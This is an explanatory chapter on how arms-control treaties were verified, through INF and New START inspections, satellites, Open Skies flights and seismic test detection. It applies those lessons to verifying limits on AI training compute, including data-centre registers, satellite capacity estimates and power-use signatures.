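The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s, its main missile of this class, in May 1991 (Harahan 2019, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*). An American and a Soviet officer both signed the inspection report.

A total ban is easier to check than a limit. Once the permitted number was zero, a single SS-20 on a road was a violation, and nobody had to count the others. The short-notice visits covered only listed sites, so inspectors could have missed a hidden stock. But crews would have had to train with those missiles and test them occasionally, in view of American satellites.

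### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The INF Treaty also let each side keep a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants. Soviet inspectors lived beside the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people near the Urals, where Soviet workers had assembled the SS-20. The first 19 Americans arrived in Moscow on 1 July 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. The American post later had 30 inspectors, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it lasted 13 years.

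Votkinsk needed monitoring because it still made the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the SS-25's first stage looked like the SS-20's from the outside, and that the finished missiles left by rail in closed canisters. An inspector who saw only the canister couldn't be sure which missile was inside.

The United States therefore installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar. It was the only part of the verification system to fall behind schedule, according to The Moscow Times (2015), and opponents in Washington such as Senator Jesse Helms used the delay to argue that nobody could verify peace. Soviet officials then objected to the machine. The two sides agreed to change its design and operation, and by the end of March 1990 it was scanning departing railcars, according to the Federation of American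 Scientists.

At missile bases, inspectors could also use neutrons to help tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 inside its canister. Missiles leave the factory without warheads, but at a base the SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 one. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, which pass through the canister wall, so a detector held at several points outside would record a different pattern from three warheads than from one.

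Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this measurement as an example of creative verification. They call the two missiles externally identical, which is too strong, since the close resemblance was in the first stage. The measurement was still a clever choice because it disrupted the base very little and revealed almost nothing about how the warheads worked. A cheater would have had to fit thick shielding inside the canister to defeat it.

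### One New START inspection, from notice to count

The US government explained the New START rules to the Senate in *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a code that its owner chose and could never change. The parties then had to keep to these deadlines:

| What a party reported | When |
| --- | --- |
| The complete list | every six months |
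| A change to the list, except in the number of warheads | within 5 days |
| A solid-fuelled missile leaving its factory | at least 48 hours before |
| The arrival of an inspection team | at least 32 hours before |
| The base the team wanted to inspect | within 4 hours after it arrived |

The notice about the factory gave the other side time to point a satellite at the gate.

Suppose a Russian team, which can have up to ten inspectors, flies to the United States to inspect a base. The Americans know when the team will land and at which of two airports, but not which base it has chosen. Each airport serves its own group of sites, so the hosts can rule out those served by the other airport. Once the team leader names a base, the hosts have an hour to stop missiles and large closed vehicles from leaving it, and to stop installing or removing warheads. They must bring the team to the base within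 24 hours.

At the base, the hosts hand over a written list of how many warheads are on each deployed missile there. The leader chooses one missile only after receiving the list. If the missile is in a silo, the inspectors use a satellite receiver to confirm that they are at the right silo, and watch from within 50 metres as the crew opens the door. The crew may remove the missile's front section and prepare it out of sight in a closed room. The inspectors search the room beforehand and watch or seal its exits.

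The crew puts covers over the warheads to hide their design. Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to look at the front section from no more than five metres away and count the covered objects. If the hosts say a covered object isn't a warhead, they have to demonstrate it, and may use a neutron detector. The inspectors first measure the natural background radiation at least 50 metres from any missile and use it to set a limit. If the object's reading is no higher than this limit, both sides record the object as non-nuclear. Finally, the inspectors search the room again, in case somebody has left a warhead behind.

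A cover that hides a warhead's shape might also hide a second warhead. A START I document published by the U.S. Department of Defense lists the SS-25's cover as 2.29 metres long and records the U.S. understanding that Russia would let inspectors take extra measurements and use seals. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that New START inspectors had to confirm an exact number of warheads instead of a maximum. A misleading cover would therefore have mattered more under New START.

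### How much do ten visits deter?

New START allowed each side ten inspections a year at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight more at places such as storage depots and repair plants. In the first year both countries used all 18 and exchanged 1,800 notifications, about five a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

If 10% of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared, ten inspections would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation. As with the sampled chips, the chance that ten missiles picked at random are all in order is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Ten is few compared with the 526 deployed missiles and bombers that Russia had in March 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

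| Share of missiles with extra warheads | Chance of finding one in 10 inspections | In 20 inspections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 65% | 88% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% |

If a country with 450 missiles put two extra warheads on 10% of them, or 45 missiles, it would gain 90 warheads, less than 6% of the treaty limit. That gain is too small to justify a 65% risk of exposure within a year. A violation on 1% of the missiles would probably go unnoticed for years, but it would add only about nine warheads, which would hardly matter.

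These figures assume that all ten visits are to missile bases. If two go to bomber bases, the chance of finding the larger violation falls to 57%. If a cheater gave true figures at whichever base the inspectors chose, the figures from successive visits would gradually add up to more than the declared total, because the written list covers every deployed missile at that base.

In January 2025, after Russia had stopped the inspections and data exchanges, the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) said that the department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024. The United States was still monitoring Russian bases by satellite, so the inspections and data exchanges had evidently provided information that satellites couldn't.

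### A register of data centres

In the running example, the two states could copy much of this system. Each would add the locations of its large data centres to the chip register, update the whole list every six months and report changes within five days. Chip makers would give notice of large shipments.

A list of chips for the country imagined earlier would have 3 million entries, about 5,700 times the number of missiles and bombers Russia had deployed. If 3% of the chips failed each year, their owners would replace about 250 a day. Software could handle that many changes, but officials couldn't discuss each discrepancy as they might discuss a missing missile.

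The closest equivalent to Votkinsk would be a chip factory, because every new chip has to leave one. But the inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile, and New START set minimum sizes for what inspectors could examine. An AI chip fits in a coat pocket, so inspectors living at a chip factory would have to compare production records with shipments, which is harder than watching a gate.

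Most of the leading chip factories are in Taiwan, and both states could rent data centres in other countries. The INF Treaty is a useful precedent because many of the missiles were in allied countries. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that inspectors needed those countries' consent, although only the two superpowers were parties. Each superpower assured the other that its allies had agreed, according to the inspection protocol reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. An AI agreement would need similar promises from several governments, some of them allied to neither side.

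Short-notice visits could follow the New START sequence, in which inspectors named the site late and the host then had an hour to freeze it. In a data centre, the freeze would have to cover data as well as equipment. Within that hour, the operator would stop deleting logs and send the secretariat a list of running jobs and a digital fingerprint of the logs.

### What made missiles easier to inspect

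The governments that signed these treaties owned the missiles and commanded their crews, so they could order a base to admit inspectors. Most large data centres belong to companies. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. National laws would have to give inspectors a right of entry, and a visit might interrupt service for customers who have nothing to do with AI training.

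The missiles were also purely military, while most data centres do civilian work. Even for missile bases, New START allowed a temporary exemption in exceptional circumstances, such as when an air base was supporting a military operation. A similar exemption for a large data centre could cover an entire training run.

Strict inspection also depends on political conditions. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I scored highest with 59, followed by New START with 57 and the INF Treaty with 54. The scores depend on the researchers' choice of weights, and they measure what a treaty provides for, not how much cheating it would catch. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since each superpower had the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks. They expect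 deep access to be harder to justify for AI. The symmetry didn't require equal forces. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty, so the United States and China might not need equal numbers of chips either.

Inspections are much less likely to catch cheating on AI. A country has to overload dozens of missiles to gain much, but it needs only one large data centre for a secret training run. If one of 100 large sites is hosting a secret run, inspectors who visit ten of them have a 10% chance of reaching it. To match the 65% in the missile example, they would have to visit 65.

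Even at the right site, inspectors may arrive too late. An overloaded missile normally stays overloaded until they come, but a 29-day training run takes up only about 8% of a year. If inspectors could recognise a run only while it was under way, they would have less than a 1% chance of catching it in ten visits. Complete logs would bring the chance back to 10%, because inspectors could look for runs that had already ended.

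Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI treaty rely mainly on continuous monitoring of compute, with visits as a backup. Every site capable of a threshold run would need monitoring devices all year round. Inspectors would visit to check that nobody had tampered with the devices and that the chips on the register were the ones connected to them.

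## What can be watched from outside a country?

A state can use its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means, to watch another country without that country's permission. Inspectors and monitoring devices inside a country need the host's permission, which Iran and Russia both withdrew. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* lists remote sensors such as photographic and infrared satellites, satellites that intercept radio signals, and radars on land, ships and aircraft. In the running case, these would let each government check the secretariat's findings for itself.

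### Why rivals agreed to be watched

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit it with setting the precedent of accepting national technical means and banning interference with them. Under Article XII, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, neither side could interfere with the other's technical means, for example by jamming or blinding a satellite, or deliberately conceal things in a way that impeded verification. SALT I, signed the same day, had the same rules.

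The concealment rule didn't require either side to change its existing construction practices. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could keep doing so, but a new roof built to hide missile launchers would be a violation. The two governments discussed doubtful cases, including accidental interference, in a joint commission.

By 1972 the two sides had been photographing each other from orbit for about a decade, and neither could stop it without attacking satellites. The Soviet Union had refused to admit inspectors, so without satellites the United States could hardly have checked any limit on missiles. In return, the Soviet Union got the same protection for its own satellites. The Heritage Foundation says that better technical means had reduced the value of secrecy to the Soviet military, so American officials could discuss limits that had been unthinkable a decade or two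 earlier. The vague wording also helped, because the United States didn't publicly admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978.

The ABM Treaty also had a rule suited to satellite monitoring. It allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, and satellites can see a large radar's location and the direction it faces. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. SALT II banned a Soviet missile, the SS-16, partly because it shared components with the permitted SS-20 and satellites would have had trouble telling their launchers apart.

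Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten non-interference clauses and seven bans on concealment in their treaty dataset, all in two-party agreements. However, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which began with 22 members, has both. This precedent matters for AI because more than two countries that host large data centres might have to accept the same clauses.

### The quarrel over encrypted telemetry

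During a test flight, a missile radios telemetry (measurements such as its acceleration) to engineers on the ground. A rival who intercepts it can work out how much weight the missile lifts and how it releases its warheads, both of which SALT II limited.

The official American commentary on SALT II, republished by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), describes a compromise that stopped short of banning encryption of telemetry altogether. A party could encrypt its telemetry except where this would impede verification of the treaty. But an outsider can't easily tell whether an encrypted signal contains something the treaty entitles it to know. If the United States had named the measurements it needed, it would also have revealed to the Soviet Union which signals it could intercept and understand.

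In 1984 and 1985, Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating SALT II. He cited encrypted telemetry among the violations when he abandoned the agreement's limits in 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

START I largely settled the matter by having the two sides exchange missile-test data instead of relying on interception. Each side had to broadcast the measurements from its tests, unencrypted with few exceptions, and then give the other side recordings and the information needed to interpret them. Neither had to reveal how well it could eavesdrop. New START kept a smaller exchange, covering up to five launches a year.

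### Bombers in the open and cameras overhead

START I also required each side, on request, to bring the heavy bombers at a chosen air base out of their hangars so that the other side's satellites could count them. Bombers that couldn't readily be moved were exempt. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) describes such cooperative measures as the inspected party "enabling" American satellite intelligence.

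The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory. Each country had to accept a yearly quota of flights set roughly by its size, up to 42 for the United States and up to 42 for Russia and Belarus together. The visiting country gave 72 hours' notice and proposed a route after arriving. The host could object for reasons of flight safety but couldn't close an area because it was secret.

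Both sides examined the aircraft beforehand to make sure its sensors stayed within agreed limits. The cameras could distinguish details down to 30 cm, and thermal sensors down to 50 cm. Officials from the host country flew along and watched the crew operate the sensors. Any member could buy copies of the pictures, which was particularly useful to countries without spy satellites. Two governments in a dispute could also look at the same photograph without revealing what their own satellites could do.

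Members of the Open Skies Treaty had flown more than 1,500 observation missions by 2020. The United States left that November, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get assurances that the remaining members wouldn't share their images with the United States.

### Inspections without inspectors

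*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed a broader version of the bomber display, called "cooperative technical means", when New START was about to expire and Russia was unwilling to readmit inspectors. A state would actively display what its rival's satellites needed to observe, whereas the older clauses only required it not to obstruct them.

The inspecting side would choose a missile silo and a time, and the host would open the silo door as a satellite passed. Crews could uncover the front of a missile so that inspectors could use satellite images to count the objects that carry its warheads. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry painted codes large enough to read from space. The two sides would also resume exchanging lists and notifications. Since nobody would have to travel, the two sides could hold more checks each year than New START allowed.

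Satellites detect large changes well. Digging one American-sized silo produces about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, and in 2021 independent analysts found hundreds of new silos in northern China. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and analysts can compare two passes to detect vehicle tracks invisible in an ordinary photograph. Morić and Korda suggest covering the roads around warhead stores with compacted sand to make tracks easier to see.

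A Russian SS-18 missile takes about 12 hours to load into its silo, so satellites that pass at shorter intervals should catch the work in progress. The IAEA times its cameras on the same principle.

Resolution is a harder problem. The best commercial satellite pictures show details as small as about 30 cm. In one picture of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda couldn't tell whether they were looking at loaded missile canisters or protective water seals. American spy satellites can see details of 10 cm or smaller, which outsiders learned in 2019 when Donald Trump posted a secret picture of a failed Iranian launch. Even a perfect picture wouldn't show whether an object on a missile was a nuclear warhead or a decoy, so a warhead count based on pictures would only be a maximum.

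Morić and Korda write that their system could provide as much transparency as New START, but they accept that it would at first be less likely to detect violations. The second claim is easier to believe. They point out that in January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation, the US government was still highly confident that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. But the government couldn't give the same assurance about the number of warheads.

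Morić and Korda take SALT II as a model. Both SALT agreements relied on national technical means, and did not allow short-notice inspections as Morić and Korda say, which makes them a stronger precedent for doing without inspectors. A more serious objection is that a host that has stopped admitting inspectors can also stop opening silo doors. Morić and Korda regard a refusal to cooperate as better evidence of cheating than most inspections produce, but although the other side would know of the refusal at once, it would have only the satellites it had before.

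### Measuring a data centre from above

A satellite can't see chips, but it can see the equipment that keeps them running. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find data centres through news reports, company statements and satellite pictures. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and most factories lack. They then estimate the power of the computing equipment from the size and number of cooling units:

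computing power in MW = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated the total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document. But manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling system's true capacity can be as much as twice or as little as half what the model predicts. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

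Other records can narrow the range. Permits for backup generators often give their number and size, though companies may change their plans. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building and settled on 147 MW. Mistakes can be much larger if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI's first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an implausible 1.5 GW, because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

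An analyst can estimate the number of chips at a site by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and cooling. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis has 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 MW, or about 1.5 kW per chip. At an assumed 1.4 kW per chip, a site estimated at 200 MW would have about 143,000 chips, with an 80% range of 102,000 to 200,000. With the slower chips of the running case, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 14 to 28 days. The chip estimate is precise enough to decide which sites need permanent inspectors, but far too rough to reveal a few thousand missing chips.

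Estimating a site's compute from outside depends as much on the type of chip as on how much electricity the site uses. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has the compute of 199,000 H100s on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by late 2028. Each megawatt would then provide about 2.7 times as much compute, so an analyst who assumed the old chips were still in place would underestimate the site's compute by that factor.

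### Which sites stand out?

At 1.4 kW each, 10,000 chips draw 14 MW, as much as many ordinary factories use. 100,000 chips draw 140 MW, enough to run an aluminium smelter producing almost 90,000 tonnes a year, and a new load of that size needs high-voltage lines and a large substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings with no distinctive features.

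Only the larger site therefore stands out. Missing the smaller one is a limited risk, because 10,000 of the slower chips need about 290 days for a threshold run, which gives other kinds of monitoring time to work. But a state could divide 100,000 chips among ten inconspicuous sites if it could train one model across all of them. It could also put all 100,000 in an old smelter that already had the power supply.

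Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and has concentrated on the United States, so this figure isn't a detection rate. Governments also have better satellites than Epoch AI, but few of the companies it studies are trying to hide a whole data centre from a hostile state.

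Satellite pictures are most useful during construction. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that parts of the foundations were still missing in a picture taken 18 days before the announcement, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Pictures of an unfinished hall may also show how many rows of servers it will hold. In Memphis, aerial photographs revealed a breach of a numerical limit by showing 35 gas turbines at the Colossus site when xAI had permission for 15.

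Once a building has its roof, pictures show its capacity but very little about its use. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that even the number and type of chips and the power they consume are hard to determine from space. The Federation of American Scientists thinks cameras are good enough for checking construction and making rough estimates of capacity, even though they can't see inside. Thermal pictures could also show whether a site is running. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres apart, while the thermal sensors allowed under Open Skies were seven times sharper. An agreement on overflights might therefore still be useful, although heat alone wouldn't show whether a building was training a model or serving customers.

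The concealment clause would need rewriting for data centres. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. In China, operators often enclose substations in buildings. The 1972 wording would allow both to continue as existing practice, and a state could copy these designs for a secret site. The two governments could require large data centres to keep their cooling equipment visible and display a registration number on the roof. An unregistered building with the same equipment would then be a reason to ask for a visit.

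### When the technical means is a hacker

Intelligence services can also break into computers, which might be the most revealing method for AI. An intruder in a data centre's network could see which jobs were running, which satellites cannot show. If hacking counted as a national technical means, a non-interference clause would seem to forbid the host from removing the intruder.

No government is likely to accept that. A satellite can photograph a missile without being able to steal or damage it, but someone who can read a data centre's logs may also be able to copy the model's weights or sabotage the training. The host can't easily tell a treaty monitor from a thief, and either could use a weakness left open for monitoring. A ban on concealment would be just as awkward, because it would stop companies from encrypting data to protect their customers.

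The ABM Treaty protected technical means only when a party used them in line with generally recognised principles of international law. By 1972 both sides accepted that satellites met this condition, but they never extended the same protection to spies inside each other's missile factories. An AI agreement could likewise protect satellites and other sensors outside the host's territory while leaving each side free to defend its networks. Both sides would probably keep hacking each other, and a government that discovered an intrusion might use it as a reason to restrict monitoring.

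START I's telemetry exchange offers a better way to get the information. The operator would give the secretariat agreed records of chip use and the information needed to interpret them, so neither state would have to reveal what information it was able to steal. The records would still need protection against forgery. As with telemetry, an intelligence service that learned by hacking that the records were false could hardly prove it without revealing how it knew.

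## Can a training run be detected at a distance, as a nuclear test is?

Satellites can't show whether a data centre is training a model. Seismometers, by contrast, can detect a single underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, and seismologists can usually work out where it happened and how large it was. If a training run gave off a comparable signal, two rival states could monitor each other's runs without inspectors or logs.

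### How an explosion differs from an earthquake

An underground explosion sends several kinds of waves through the earth. P-waves arrive first, and they push and pull the rock in the direction they travel. S-waves shake the rock from side to side and move at about 60% of the speed of P-waves. Surface waves spread along the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so it produces strong P-waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, which produces stronger S-waves and surface waves.

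The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains how analysts use these differences. They first work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. They then adjust a trial location, depth and time until the predicted arrival times match the recorded ones. An event deeper than about 10 km is unlikely to be an explosion.

Analysts identify the remaining events by comparing the strength of the P-waves with that of the surface waves. Small events produce surface waves too weak to measure, so analysts instead compare high-frequency P-waves and S-waves recorded at stations within about 1,600 km. The work is continuous because about 21 events above magnitude 4 occur every day, and the number grows about tenfold for each unit of magnitude below that.

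### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

In 1958 the physicists Brown and Bethe warned in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground* that underground testing, which engineers had devised to eliminate fallout, might also be the best way to hide a test. The idea of setting off a bomb in a large cavity to muffle its seismic waves came a year later. Corden describes how this worry shaped the American proposal of 1962, which required seismic stations on Soviet territory and inspections of suspicious events.

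In early 1963, the two sides deadlocked over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, while still disagreeing about inspection procedures and treaty language. If the instruments left 50 doubtful events a year and one was a test, inspectors choosing events at random would have a 6% chance of reaching the test with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. Choosing the most suspicious events would improve those odds, but neither quota could have resolved every doubtful event, and each visit would have given the inspectors an opportunity to spy.

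The treaty signed that year therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests with its own technical means. Both superpowers moved their testing underground.

### How large was the explosion?

For an explosion in hard rock, in a region where P-waves travel well, the National Research Council relates magnitude to yield as follows:

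m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude of the P-waves and Y is the yield in kilotons of TNT. One kiloton gives a magnitude of 4.45, and 150 kilotons gives 6.08. The formula applies to the former Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan and the Chinese one at Lop Nor. The rock under Nevada, where the United States tested its bombs, weakens P-waves more, so the constant there is 4.05.

This geological difference led to a long quarrel about Soviet compliance. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Stations abroad could easily detect explosions of that size, but Ronald Reagan's administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Under the Nevada formula, a lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons, with a magnitude of 6.08, would appear to be about 510 kilotons, or 3.4 times its actual yield. Even a slightly smaller offset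 of 0.35 units would inflate the estimate 2.9 times. American officials did correct for the geology, but critics argued that they hadn't corrected enough.

In 1988 the two countries held joint experiments in which each let the other's scientists measure one of its tests from close by. Seismologists could then compare the yield measured at the test site in Kazakhstan with the magnitude that distant stations recorded. One explosion couldn't calibrate every part of the site, but it gave both governments a common reference. They ratified the treaty in 1990, with a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests.

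### Muffling a bomb

If a bomb explodes in a large enough cavity, most of its energy goes into compressing the gas inside the cavity instead of crushing the surrounding rock. Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton American test in 1966, achieved the best result on record, with a seismic signal about 70 times weaker than normal. Engineers set it off in a salt cavity in Mississippi that an earlier, much larger bomb had created.

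For events below magnitude 4, the National Research Council replaces the 0.75 in the formula with 1.0, because the lower figure reflects the practice of burying larger bombs deeper. The muffled kiloton, entered as one-seventieth of a kiloton, then has a magnitude of 2.6 instead of 3.1, which makes it much harder to detect. The table is adapted from the study's estimates for 2010, with yields in tonnes of TNT.

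| Stations and chance of detection | Magnitude | Ordinary test | Muffled in hard rock | Muffled in salt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearby, 10% | 2.2 | 6 | 100–200 | 400 |
| Nearby, 90% | 2.8 | 20 | 400–900 | 1,600 |
| Distant, 10% | 3.0 | 40 | 700–1,400 | 2,500 |
| Distant, 90% | 3.4 | 90 | 1,700–3,600 | 6,200 |

The figures for distant stations apply to Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America. A government planning to cheat would rely on the 10% rows, where it has a 90% chance of escaping detection in any one test. That chance falls to 73% over three tests, and developing a new weapon usually takes several. A government that only wants to confirm that one design works might accept the risk of a single test.

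The table also overstates how well a country could hide a test. When the Soviet Union tried muffling an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in 1976, the signal was only 12 to 15 times weaker than normal, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it. Fully muffling 5 kilotons would take a spherical cavity about 73 metres across and 900 metres underground, according to the National Research Council. Muffling also works less well at high frequencies, which nearby stations can record. Nobody has tried muffling a nuclear explosion in hard rock.

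### The network and its missing inspectors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna preparing for the treaty, is building a network of 337 facilities: 170 seismic stations, 60 that detect very low-pitched sound in the air, 11 that monitor the oceans, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles or gases, and 16 laboratories. By February 2026, 307 had been certified (CTBTO, 2026). The organisation shares the data with its members, who judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

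The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The first, in 2006, had a yield below one kiloton and a magnitude of 4.1, and 22 seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada found radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out through cracks in the rock. The second test, in 2009, was larger, and 61 stations recorded it, but the network found no radioactive xenon from it.

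These successes were less clear-cut than they look. Comparing P-waves with surface waves nearly screened out both North Korean explosions as earthquakes, and experts had the screening rule changed in 2010. The tests were also easier to identify because North Korea has few earthquakes and announced them.

The CTBTO says the network can identify events consistent with a nuclear test of about 500 tonnes or more. Its stations detect much smaller events, but a weak signal may not show what caused it. In such cases, the treaty allows on-site inspections of up to 1,000 square kilometres if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree. The National Research Council thinks unhindered inspectors would very probably find evidence of a test above about 100 tonnes if they knew where to look. But the treaty's inspection powers begin only when it enters into force, and nine of the 44 states whose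 ratification it needs, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it.

Nuclear tests with yields below about a tonne of TNT are practically impossible to detect from abroad. The National Research Council could not identify any significant advantage a state would gain from them, so a monitoring system can miss them and still meet the American standard of effective verification.

### The disputed event of 22 June 2020

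On 6 February 2026, the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of secret nuclear testing, including a test on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 11 February China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited this reply when he rejected the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

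On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the event occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. He said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded it and that China had muffled the explosion. GB News' *China 'carries out nuclear test in desert'* reports that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion and said it didn't look like mining blasts.

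That day the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, confirmed that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. He said they were far below the 500-tonne level, so nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone. His two statements are compatible, since the network can record an event that is too weak to identify, but each government could quote the one that suited it.

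About 370 seismic events of magnitude 2.75 or greater occur worldwide every day. By the National Research Council's formula for small events, that magnitude corresponds to an unmuffled explosion of about 20 tonnes. Lop Nor has no thick salt deposits, so China would have had to muffle a test there in hard rock. If muffling made the explosion appear 20 to 40 times smaller, as assumed, the actual yield would have been 400 to 800 tonnes. The American claim is physically possible, but it depends on a technique that no country is known to have used successfully in that kind of rock.

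The locations don't help the American case much. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, notes that both events were more than 100 km from the northern edge of the test site. The coordinates reproduced in JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) put them almost 60 km apart. Unless those positions are badly wrong, a single explosion could not have caused both events. The United States may have unpublished intelligence, but the public evidence doesn't show that China tested a bomb.

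VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, notes that the CTBTO can't pursue the claim without inspections and the treaty's clarification procedures, and that this gets harder with time. Argon-37, the longest-lived of the gases inspectors would look for, has a half-life of 35 days. About 59 half-lives had passed by February 2026, so practically none of the gas would be left. Inspectors could still search for a cavity or drill for longer-lived debris if they had a precise location and the right to enter.

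### What does a training run give off?

No known signal from the computation in a training run reaches a sensor abroad. At 1.4 kW per chip, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the slower chips uses as much energy as an explosion of about 84 kilotons. An underground nuclear test releases its energy in a fraction of a second, into rock that carries the seismic waves across borders, while the 100,000-chip campus would release the same energy over 29 days, nearly all of it as warm air or water.

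The best clues to a training run are in the data center's electricity use. Chips that train a model together tend to calculate and exchange results in step, so a large cluster's power use can rise and fall every few seconds. Training also keeps the chips busy day and night for weeks, while the load from serving customers usually rises and falls with their waking hours. But a rival would need a meter on the site or access to the power grid to measure these patterns. A satellite can record heat, but the cooling system evens out the rapid swings before the heat leaves the building.

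The host can also change the pattern of power use. Operators already have an innocent reason to smooth out power swings, because the swings can disturb the grid. They can do this with batteries or by giving waiting chips useless work. A state could also schedule customer work at night to make the daily pattern less informative. For these reasons, power readings are much weaker evidence than seismic waves, which differ between explosions and earthquakes because of the physics of the source.

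Scher and Thiergart suggest that temporary access to the operator's code could make power readings more useful by giving analysts correctly labelled examples from the same machines. The 1988 experiments did something similar for seismology. Each state could let the other measure a few agreed jobs on its clusters, some of them training and some not. The states would have to repeat this for each new generation of chips, whereas the rock at a test site stays the same.

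Network traffic is also hard to monitor from a distance. Within one data centre, the chips exchange results over internal cables, and nothing useful reaches an outsider. If several sites train one model, they have to send updates over longer cables, where the amount of traffic might be revealing even if the contents are encrypted. A rival would still need to tap the cables or get records from the companies that run them.

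An undeclared run also looks exactly like a declared one. The test-ban treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, so an analyst who identifies one has found a violation. In the running case, an analyst who recognises training from a power meter can't tell whether it is a violation until somebody compares it with the declarations. That comparison is easy if the run has a known site and date, and much harder if many smaller jobs are under way in different places.

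### Splitting a run, or slowing it down

A state could try to hide a training run by dividing it among many sites. Spreading 100,000 of the slower chips over 70 data centres would reduce the signal at each site by about the same factor as the Sterling cavity muffled a nuclear explosion. Each site would have about 1,430 chips and draw 2 MW, an ordinary load for a factory. The run would still take 29 days if the sites could work together without delay.

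Whether separate sites can train a model together over ordinary connections depends mostly on how often they must exchange updates. An update for the trillion-weight model in the earlier example is 8 × 10¹² bits. If each site sent one every ten seconds, it would need a connection of 800 billion bits a second, which would be conspicuous and expensive. If each site trained alone for 500 ten-second steps before sending an update, the average would fall to 1.6 billion bits a second, which an ordinary commercial fibre line can carry.

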